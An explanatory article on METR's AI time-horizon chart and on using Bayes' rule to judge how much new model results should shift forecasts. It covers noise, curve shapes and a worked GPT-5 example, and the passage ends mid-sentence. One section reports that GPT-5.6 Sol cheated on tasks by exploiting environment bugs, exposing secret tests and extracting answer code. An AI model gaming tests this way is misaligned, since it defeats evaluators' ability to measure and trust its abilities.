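# How much a few new AI model results should change a contested forecast

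## The dispute over AI trends and the ideas needed to follow it

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence start from a trend line. Researchers give successive AI models the same tasks, plot each model's score against its release date, draw a line through the points and extend it into the future. Forecasters disagree about whether the line will stay straight, bend upwards or flatten out. Each new model adds a point to the plot, and people often argue about whether that point should change anyone's mind.

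Much of the dispute over AI trends now concerns one chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. The chart shows how long a software task each model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A *New York Times* article that The Indian Express reprinted describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing down or speeding up, or for confirmation of what they already believed.

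*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the chart, found that the length of task AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, landed above that trend line. If o3 belonged to the same trend, chance would produce a gap that large about six times in a thousand. A forecaster who expected progress to speed up could call that a confirmation. That same month, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) had listed the quick pace of recent models among its reasons for taking a speed-up seriously, while noting that this rested on few data points. A sceptic could answer that one more point proves nothing. *How to game the METR plot* objects to how much people infer from the chart, and says that 14 prompts "ruled AI discourse in 2025". Kwa and colleagues themselves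 thought the recent acceleration might be noise.

People have disagreed about the chart from the start. Many readers took METR's paper as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years, whereas Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called the ones on software engineering much too conservative. Whether she revised her view too soon or too late depends on how much a few results should change a forecast.

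### How METR obtains a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The rate is usually 50%, and "time horizon" without a percentage refers to the 50% time horizon.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to complete. For its 2025 paper, it assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's staff timed themselves on the very short tasks, and it hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the longer ones. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take eight hours or more. METR discards failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful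 times as the task's length. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current set, the length is an expert's estimate instead.

Then the AI model attempts the same tasks. A program around the model lets it run commands and read the output. In the 2025 paper each model got about eight tries at each task, and METR counted every try as a success or a failure. Success is common on the short tasks and rare on the long ones, and METR fits a smooth falling curve, a logistic curve, to the pattern:

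P(success) = σ( β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. h is the time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half, because the difference of logarithms is zero when t = h and σ(0) = 1/2.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, from METR, puts the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at about one hour. Lifland and Jurkovic take 15 minutes as its 80% time horizon. Those two values determine the whole curve. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, since 80% success means four successes for each failure, and 1 to 1 at one hour. An hour is two doublings of 15 minutes, so each doubling of task length halves the odds (β is about 0.69). The odds are therefore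 2 to 1 (67%) for a half-hour task, 1 to 2 (33%) for a two-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) for a four-hour task.

A one-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people about an hour. The model itself usually finishes much faster. The success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeds on a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, writes in a note for METR that horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software.

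METR estimates each model's horizon from its successes and failures, and only then plots it against the model's release date. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in the fit, so the method does not build in the exponential growth on the chart.

The other measure that often comes up in these disputes is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. Unlike a time horizon, which is measured in human working time, an ECI score is in points that don't correspond to any everyday unit.

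### Counting in doublings

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes. On a linear axis that shows both, every model before 2024 lies flat along the bottom. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each equal step up is a doubling, and o3 sits 11.7 doublings above GPT-2, a factor of 3,300. Growth with a constant doubling time forms a straight line on this scale, which is why METR's chart looks close to a straight line.

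Errors can also be measured in doublings. Suppose a model's true horizon is 110 minutes and the test gives either 55 or 220. The second error is twice as large as the first in minutes, but each result is off by one doubling. Doublings suit this measurement because the error bars on a single model have historically spanned about a factor of two in each direction.

The number of doublings times the doubling time gives the calendar time needed to reach a longer horizon. Kwa and colleagues use the example of o1, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take eight more doublings. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach it 4.8 years after o1. If the test had overstated o1's horizon by a factor of two, the date would be about 0.6 years later, because one more doubling would be needed. If the doubling time were twice as long,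 the date would be 4.8 years later.

If the horizon had grown from o1's 39 minutes at the long-run pace of one doubling every 207 days, o3, released four months later, would have scored about 60 minutes. It scored 110 minutes, nearly nine-tenths of a doubling more.

However, doublings of the horizon are not necessarily equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ fairly little in difficulty for AI models. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold and cover the same distance on the chart.

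### Three readings of the same points

The simplest reading is steady exponential growth, which is what METR fits. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly (a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date). They didn't try more complex curves because, with only 12 frontier models, extra parameters would probably fit the noise. If extended, the line reaches month-long tasks around mid-2029. The exponential fit describes the data so far, but they note that an AI able to do every task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the trend would have to outrun an exponential at some point if such a system ever arrived.

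Readers associate *AI 2027* with superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. In that scenario, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. The scenario is less closely tied to the superexponential curve than its reputation suggests. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explains in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team saw 2027 as one of the likeliest years, and that the timelines forecast mostly set out their reasoning and did not generate the plot. In that forecast, Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to steady exponential growth and 10% to slowing growth. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%.

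Besides citing the recent pace, they argued that each doubling in length adds less difficulty as tasks get longer. For a person, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects, since someone who can plan and correct course over a month can mostly do so over two. They doubted whether this applies to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* goes further, arguing that the superexponential phase is well under way for software work whose results are easy to check, because a model that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can continue indefinitely.

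In Lifland and Jurkovic's version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D, all the doublings together take D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10D. With their central value of 4.5 months for D, the horizon would become infinite after 45 months, and its line on a log scale would curve upwards until it was vertical.

The remaining camp expects growth to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped (logistic) curves to METR's data, with one component for the abilities of base models and one for what "reasoning" training added. It places the bend in the base component just after September 2024 and predicts that the reasoning component will bend soon, with a plateau in the near future. On a log scale, the predicted line climbs, bends and goes flat. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that the early part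 of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential. When the data cover only that early part, small differences in them can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

A calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. All three curves start from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, and their next doubling takes 207 days, so they differ only in shape. The curve that levels off is assumed to have a ceiling of two working months.

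| Shape of the curve | Horizon of one working month (167 hours) | Horizon of ten working years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | end of 2028 | late 2032 |
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | early 2028 | summer 2029 |
| Levelling off at two working months | summer 2029 | never |

Ten working years was Lifland's central estimate of the horizon, at 80% reliability, that a superhuman coder would need on an extension of METR's tasks. The three dates for reaching a working month lie within about a year and a half of each other, but the dates for ten working years are far apart. (METR's mid-2029 date for the working month is later than the steady exponential's date here because METR's line passes below o3.) Kwa similarly points out that in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the *AI 2027* forecast, the single parameter for how superexponential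 growth will be can shift the date of automated coding between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the arithmetic for moving between rival readings. Suppose a baker suspects that her oven runs hot. She puts the chance at 20%, so the odds are 1 to 4. She knows that hot ovens burn six loaves in ten and sound ones two in ten. Today's loaf comes out burnt. That result is three times as probable with a hot oven as with a sound one, so she multiplies her odds by three and gets 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. In general, for two rival hypotheses A and B:

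P(A | result) / P(B | result) = P(A) / P(B) × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

The vertical bar means "given". Her prior is the 20% probability she gave to a hot oven before taking the loaf into account, and her posterior is the 43% she gave it afterwards. The multiplier, 3, is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

The burnt loaf is evidence of a hot oven because sound ovens seldom burn bread. If sound ovens also burned six loaves in ten, the factor would be 1 and she would learn nothing, however well the loaf matched her suspicion. A good loaf would have halved her odds to 1 to 8, because its probability is 0.4 with a hot oven and 0.8 with a sound one. A second burnt loaf would triple the odds again only if it were independent of the first. If both came from the same sugary dough, which scorches in any oven, the second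 would add little.

Lifland and Jurkovic's percentages are priors in this sense. Lifland's starting odds of superexponential versus steady exponential growth were 1 to 1, and Jurkovic's were 4 to 5. How far a result like o3's should shift those odds depends on how probable such a score is under each kind of growth. People tend to skip the probability under steady growth, but even then a model can score above the trend, either because the test overstated its ability or because it really was strong for its release date.

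### Whether, how fast and along what curve

Calculating a Bayes factor requires specifying two hypotheses to compare, and people who disagree about a new model are often comparing different ones. A result may be evidence about whether the quantity is rising at all, how fast it is rising, or what shape of curve it follows.

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that time horizons have risen. They doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2 and o3, so an error of one doubling in either model's time horizon makes little difference. Even the forecast of a plateau includes this large earlier rise.

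Speed is the slope of the line on the log scale, and estimating it takes several models spread over time. Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single model's horizon because many of the errors are shared. For example, a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's score but barely changes the slope. The slope still depends on which models are included. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days from models released since 2019 and 89 days from those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts the current pace at about tenfold a year (3.3 doublings), compared with threefold (1.6 doublings) before 2024.

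The dispute over the curve's shape is about whether the growth rate keeps changing. A trend may speed up once, at a breakpoint, and then hold its new pace. On a log scale, that looks like two straight lines, whereas superexponential growth never settles into a straight line. *METR Time Horizons* accepts the tenfold pace but expects a slower one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. Kwa and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost. So a person can agree with *AI 2027* that horizons have been growing faster since 2024 and still reject its curve.

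More recent points do not settle the dispute by themselves, partly because the newest models have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

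## Estimating how noisy one model's result is

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's January 2026 revision gives 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. To judge whether that result is unusually far from a trend line, a reader needs the width of the interval in doublings, the same unit as its distance from the line.

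The conversion treats test errors as following a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation measures how wide the bell is. About two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value, and 95% fall within 1.96. A 95% interval therefore spans 3.92 standard deviations from end to end. On a base-2 logarithmic scale the length of the interval is log₂(upper / lower), so:

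measurement noise, in doublings = log₂(upper / lower) / 3.92

The upper limit of GPT-5's 95% interval is 4.1 times the lower limit, or 2.04 doublings. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.52 doublings. If a model's true horizon is two hours and the noise is half a doubling, its measured horizon would fall between 85 and 170 minutes about two thirds of the time.

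The table applies the formula to four models. METR's January figures cover o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR measured on both its old and new sets of tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, comes from journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last two columns convert each side of the interval separately by dividing it by 1.96.

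| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Noise (doublings) | Lower side | Upper side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 289 min | 110 to 1,268 min | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.25 |

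Kwa's January note for METR describes error bars of a factor of two each way as the historical norm, which implies a standard error of 0.51 doublings. Half a doubling is therefore a fair default for a model whose horizon lies well inside the range of the tasks. When the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best, which is a margin of 0.14 or 0.26 doublings.

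### What the interval measures

METR gets the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random and refitting the curve many times. Each round draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, as Alexander Barry explains in a March 2026 note for METR. A family can be drawn twice in one round and not at all in the next. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

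So the interval mostly describes how far the horizon might have moved if METR had written a different set of tasks of the same kind. Rerunning the same tasks changes the result much less. When METR moved to new testing software and reran the old tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56 to 59 minutes and Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more, from 122 to 164, but that is only 0.43 of a doubling.

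Extra attempts at the same task add surprisingly little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model would pass every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks it tries. In METR's data, this happens on 83% of tasks. A model that has solved a task once will usually solve it again, so eight attempts at one task provide far less information than attempts at eight different tasks. METR can narrow the interval mainly by adding tasks.

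### Why noise grows near the hardest tasks

Estimating where a model's success curve crosses 50% requires tasks on both sides of that point. There are plenty for a model with a one-hour horizon, which mostly passes half-hour tasks and mostly fails four-hour tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, nearly every task is shorter than the horizon. METR's set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours.

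When there is little data beyond the crossing point, the estimated horizon depends on how steeply the curve falls, and that steepness has to be inferred from shorter tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, they reach 1 to 1 after two doublings, and the horizon is 8 hours. If the curve is modestly shallower, so that each doubling divides the odds by only 1.41, they reach 1 to 1 after four doublings, and the horizon is 32 hours, four times as long.

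In one experiment, Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes became a success. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. When the curve is fitted, a failure with a predicted probability of one in a thousand counts ten times as heavily against it as a failure at even odds. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore make the whole curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% earlier.

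Single tasks also start to matter. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved Opus 4.6's result from 14 and a half hours, the figure he remembered, to something like 8 or 20 hours. His colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Earlier models had a similar problem in the two- to four-hour range. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's first set. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of those between one and two hours but failed all six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The fit put its horizon at 59 minutes.

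Adding longer tasks reduces the noise. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the noise on Opus 4.5 fell from 0.90 to 0.54, as the table shows. But such tasks are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's arithmetic one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many candidates would have to leave their jobs to try it. METR extended the range in November 2026. The new version includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of its own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

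### What the interval leaves out

Bootstrapping redraws the tasks but keeps METR's method fixed. In his March note, Barry asked how far the horizons would move if METR had made other reasonable choices. He had reason to ask, because METR had just found a mistake in its fitting procedure. The procedure penalised steep curves (regularisation, a standard way to avoid fitting noise), which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or 0.32 of a doubling. The January values in the table predate the correction.

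One alternative is to score models only on the tasks METR has kept private. About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI company could have trained on them. Excluding the public tasks changes most models' results by 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on four of them, and on one of those the success rate rose from zero to 100%.

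That looks suspicious, and METR asked Anthropic about it. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 generally does well on this type of optimisation problem. Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. The drop also greatly affects how people read the chart. Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If GPT-5.2 stays at roughly 6 hours, the private tasks alone cut that lead from one doubling to about a quarter of a doubling.

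Barry also tried other shapes for the success curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that impose no formula. The results for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of about 1.5. To see which shape predicts best, he left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the omitted family. The version that gives every model the same steepness predicted best. His figures imply that it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

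He worries most about error in the human times. He compared people who had completed the same task and found that 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. When METR relies on an estimate instead, the factor is four. The noise is about 1.1 doublings for one person's time and 1.5 for an estimate. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the 1.1 to about 0.6, but METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

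Such errors even out across many tasks in the middle of the range but not at the top. The longest group includes both tasks that really are long and tasks whose length someone overestimated, so its recorded lengths are too high on average. A model that solves those tasks then gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, Barry added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The standard fit for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 38 minutes, and three other fits gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. He warns against relying on these numbers because the true correction for frontier models could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Horizons for models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

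Nearly all of these alternatives give estimates within the published interval, and Barry still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the alternatives lower the estimate. The bootstrap interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further up than down, to 66 hours, whereas the method's known weaknesses suggest that 12 hours is more likely too high than too low, which a wider interval alone would not show.

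Even with a perfect test, some models would fall above or below the trend, because companies differ in skill and spending. This scatter adds to measurement noise, and METR's interval for a single model doesn't include it.

### When equal multiples are not equal progress

METR's formula has each doubling of human time add the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in October 2026. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which can rise at different rates but never fall:

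log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here t is the human time, α is the ability of the AI model, and f converts human time into difficulty. All 26 AI models share one f. Barry had tried a separate flexible curve for each model, but this didn't improve accuracy, probably because one model has too few results to reveal a shape. Sharing f solves this by pooling the results of all the models. The two statisticians fitted their curves to four fifths of the task families, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every family. The shared curve did better than a straight line with a common steepness on all 12 of their accuracy measures, but for most single models the improvement was too small to tell apart from chance.

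Their f rises fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so equal multiples of the horizon are not always equal progress. A model's horizon is the time at which the curve reaches the model's ability, and where the curve is flat, a slight change in ability changes the horizon a lot. If f rises a quarter as fast there as elsewhere, the same error in ability produces four times the error in the horizon, measured in doublings. Under the new fit, some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

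Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their ability scores and compared them with METR's published horizons. The two series were almost identical, and METR's horizons were closer to these scores than to Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. By forcing a straight line through the flat stretch, METR seems to have measured something close to ability itself. Equal steps on its chart may then be roughly equal steps in ability after all, but the minutes marked on the axis would be wrong for models of the GPT-4 era.

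The fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so this correction barely changes the newest points. It affects trends that start in 2023 or 2024 more, because the frontier models of that time had horizons inside the flat stretch. Difficulty also may not keep rising evenly on tasks longer than a day. Another flat stretch there would make horizons jump with little real improvement, and a steep one would slow their growth.

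### A result that depends on how METR scores cheating

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and obtained three very different horizons from one set of runs. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same standard setup.

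METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

When attempts that involved cheating count as failures, the interval is 5 to 40 hours. The formula converts this into noise of 0.77 doublings, which seems reasonable compared with the other models. Discarding those attempts instead raises the estimate by 2.7 doublings, and counting them as successes raises it by more than 4.5. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. According to its tracking page, human reviewers check runs that software or staff have flagged, so the result also depends on how many cheats they catch. Prompts and the wording of tasks may change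 the cheating rate too.

It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable judgement about the model's risks, but a forecaster cannot count it as new evidence for the trend, because it was partly based on the trend.

### Errors that models share

All the models face the same tasks, so many errors affect them all together. Suppose two models released a year apart have true horizons of 1 hour and 8 hours. The horizon has doubled three times, once every four months. If METR's human times are all 25% too long, the chart shows 1.25 hours and 10 hours. Both points are wrong, but the gap is still three doublings, so the doubling time is still four months.

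METR averages human times using the geometric mean, for strong and weak models alike. The ordinary average would be about 25% higher, according to Kwa's January note.

An error that grows with task length, however, changes the measured doubling time. Suppose models go from 1-hour tasks to 8-hour tasks in a year, doubling every four months. If METR has the right length for the 1-hour tasks but records the 8-hour tasks as taking 16 hours, the chart shows four doublings instead of three, and the doubling time appears to be three months. Kwa credits this concern to his colleague Tom Cunningham, who observed that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent speedup in 2025.

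METR's change of tasks in January 2026 had a comparable effect. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With older estimates lower and recent ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which changes the measured trend. Comparisons between forecasts made before and after the revision need to account for this.

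Shared errors also make comparisons between two models more precise than their separate intervals suggest. If each model's result has noise of 0.5 and the errors are unrelated, the difference between the results has noise of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that noise falls to 0.5. METR bootstraps each model separately, so readers can't calculate the correlation from its published intervals. Kwa says only that error bars on comparisons are "a bit smaller".

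### Putting a number on the noise

For a single new result, the following steps give a usable figure:

1. Convert the published interval with the formula. Where there is no interval and the horizon is well within the range of the tasks, use 0.5.
2. If the interval is lopsided, use the side facing the value in question. To ask whether Opus 4.6 might really have a 6-hour horizon, take 0.64 and not 0.95.
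3. For Opus 4.5 and anything stronger on the same tasks, repeat the calculation with a lower horizon. For Opus 4.6, Barry's corrections suggest about 7.5 hours. A conclusion that needs the full 12 hours depends on METR's choice of method.
4. When comparing two models, square their noise figures, add them and take the square root. Treat the answer as slightly too large if METR tested both on the same tasks. If one horizon is much longer than the other, remember that errors in the long tasks do not cancel.
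5. Do not assign a figure to a result above 16 hours on METR's 2026 task set, or to one that changes by several doublings with the scoring of cheats. The first kind shows at most that a model is very capable, and the second should stay out of the calculation.

At 196 days per doubling, a model released four months after another should be about 0.6 of a doubling ahead, but the noise on the gap may be 0.7 of a doubling. The later model could therefore easily score below the earlier one even if progress had continued exactly on schedule.

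METR responds to complaints about imprecise points by saying that it built the chart to estimate the slope. Kwa says the trend comes out much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, a difference of 2.6 doublings. The choice of curve also has little effect on the slope. In the discussion below *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity replaced the logistic curve with a straight line, which fitted some models very badly, and still found exponential growth. Over the 11.7 doublings from GPT-2 to o3, noise of 0.7 doublings changes the average doubling time by only about 6%. The long-run slope can therefore be trustworthy even though most of the points on it are not. A claim that progress sped up within the past year rests on far fewer doublings and on the long tasks that METR has measured least well.

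## Calculating how far new results should move a belief

Once a result has a noise figure, each side of the dispute writes down the score it expects from a new model and how far the actual score could reasonably land from that value. These two numbers define a bell curve for each side. When the score arrives, the height of each curve at that score measures how probable that side had considered it. The ratio of the two heights is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds.

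Few forecasters publish a standard deviation, but you can calculate one from percentiles. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. As she recounts in Planned Obsolescence, her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Those percentiles are 1.68 standard deviations apart on a bell curve. Going from 15 hours to 40 takes 1.42 doublings, and dividing 1.42 by 1.68 gives a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings.

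People often leave out the spread of results a forecast allows. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's first scores on the forum LessWrong, the 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s superexponential model, whose line reached four hours at the end of 2025. The reader may have been right, but didn't say how far below the line a score could fall if the superexponential model were true, or how probable 25 minutes was under the alternative. The reader also compared a score from August with a prediction for December.

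### A worked example with GPT-5

The scores in this example are real, but the prior and the spreads are illustrative. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 164 days later. The rise is log₂(214 / 60), or 1.83 doublings. Both horizons are above the 2-to-30-minute range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes, so a doubling means roughly the same thing anywhere between 60 and 214 minutes.

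One of the two competing trends doubles every seven months and the other every four. In 164 days the slower trend gains 0.77 doublings, which would put GPT-5 at 102 minutes. The faster one gains 1.35, which would put it at 153 minutes, and GPT-5's actual result was higher than both predictions.

For the spread, take measurement noise of 0.5 doublings and scatter of 0.4. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the total is √(0.5² + 0.4²), or 0.64. GPT-5's score is then 1.66 standard deviations above the slower trend's prediction and 0.76 above the faster trend's. When the two bell curves are equally wide, the ratio of their heights simplifies to:

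Bayes factor = exp( (z_slow² − z_fast²) / 2 ) = exp( (1.66² − 0.76²) / 2 ) ≈ 3

Here z is the distance from each prediction in standard deviations. The result is about three times as probable under the faster trend. Someone who gave that trend a 30% chance had odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by three gives 9 to 7, or a 56% chance.

The two predictions are only 0.58 doublings apart, less than the spread of 0.64, so this comparison was unlikely to be decisive. If GPT-5 had scored 153 minutes, as the faster trend predicted, the factor would have been only 1.5. A score of 125 minutes would have favoured neither trend. Each further doubling of the score multiplies the factor by about four.

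A score of 214 minutes can favor a rival trend over the slower one by a Bayes factor of at most 4, whatever the rival's speed. A rival that predicted exactly 214 minutes would reach that limit, and METR's estimate of 89 days per doubling since 2024 comes very close. But METR fitted that trend to models that include GPT-5, so anyone who uses it as the rival counts the same result twice.

### What the factor of three depends on

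The scatter of 0.4 is an assumption, and the factor depends on it. The factor would be 6 if every model fell exactly on the trend, and about 1.7 if the scatter were 0.8.

The calculation also treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 60 minutes as exact, but that score has measurement error too. If Sonnet's position is as uncertain as GPT-5's, the variance (the square of the spread) doubles and the factor falls to about 1.7. The 30% then becomes a little over 42%. Doubling the variance somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because METR gave both models the same tasks and some of the errors cancel. If the measurement errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 2.2.

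Choosing a different starting model can remove almost all of the evidence. OpenAI released o3 113 days before GPT-5, and METR's revised horizon for it is 121 minutes. GPT-5 gained 0.82 doublings over o3, while the slower trend predicts 0.53 and the faster one 0.93. Even if we treat o3's score as exact, the factor is only 1.1. Most of the unusual progress in the original comparison had happened by o3's release, so someone who updated on o3 in April had little left to learn from GPT-5 in August. Comparing both models with Sonnet counts much of the same rise twice.

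The choice of tasks also matters. On METR's earlier task set, Sonnet scored 56 minutes and GPT-5 scored 138, a rise of 1.30 doublings. That is almost exactly what the faster trend predicts, yet the factor is only 1.4, which raises a 30% belief to 38%. If the March correction to the curve fitting in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered GPT-5's 214 minutes by the full 20% and didn't change Sonnet's score, the factor would be 1.9.

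GPT-5's result favoured the faster trend under all of these choices, but under most of them the evidence is weaker than a factor of three. A factor of two would move someone from 30% to 46%.

### Treating speed as a continuous quantity

Progress could have a doubling time other than four or seven months, so a forecaster can instead use a bell curve over all possible speeds, measured in doublings a year. Suppose her central estimate is a seven-month doubling time, which is 1.71 doublings a year, and her standard deviation is 0.5 doublings a year. She then gives a probability of about two in three to a doubling time between 5.4 and 9.9 months.

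GPT-5 gained 1.83 doublings on Sonnet in 0.45 of a year, a speed of 4.1 doublings a year. To find the error in that speed, divide the spread of 0.64 doublings by 0.45 years, which gives 1.43 doublings a year. The new estimate should fall somewhere between 1.71 and 4.1, and the weight formula determines where:

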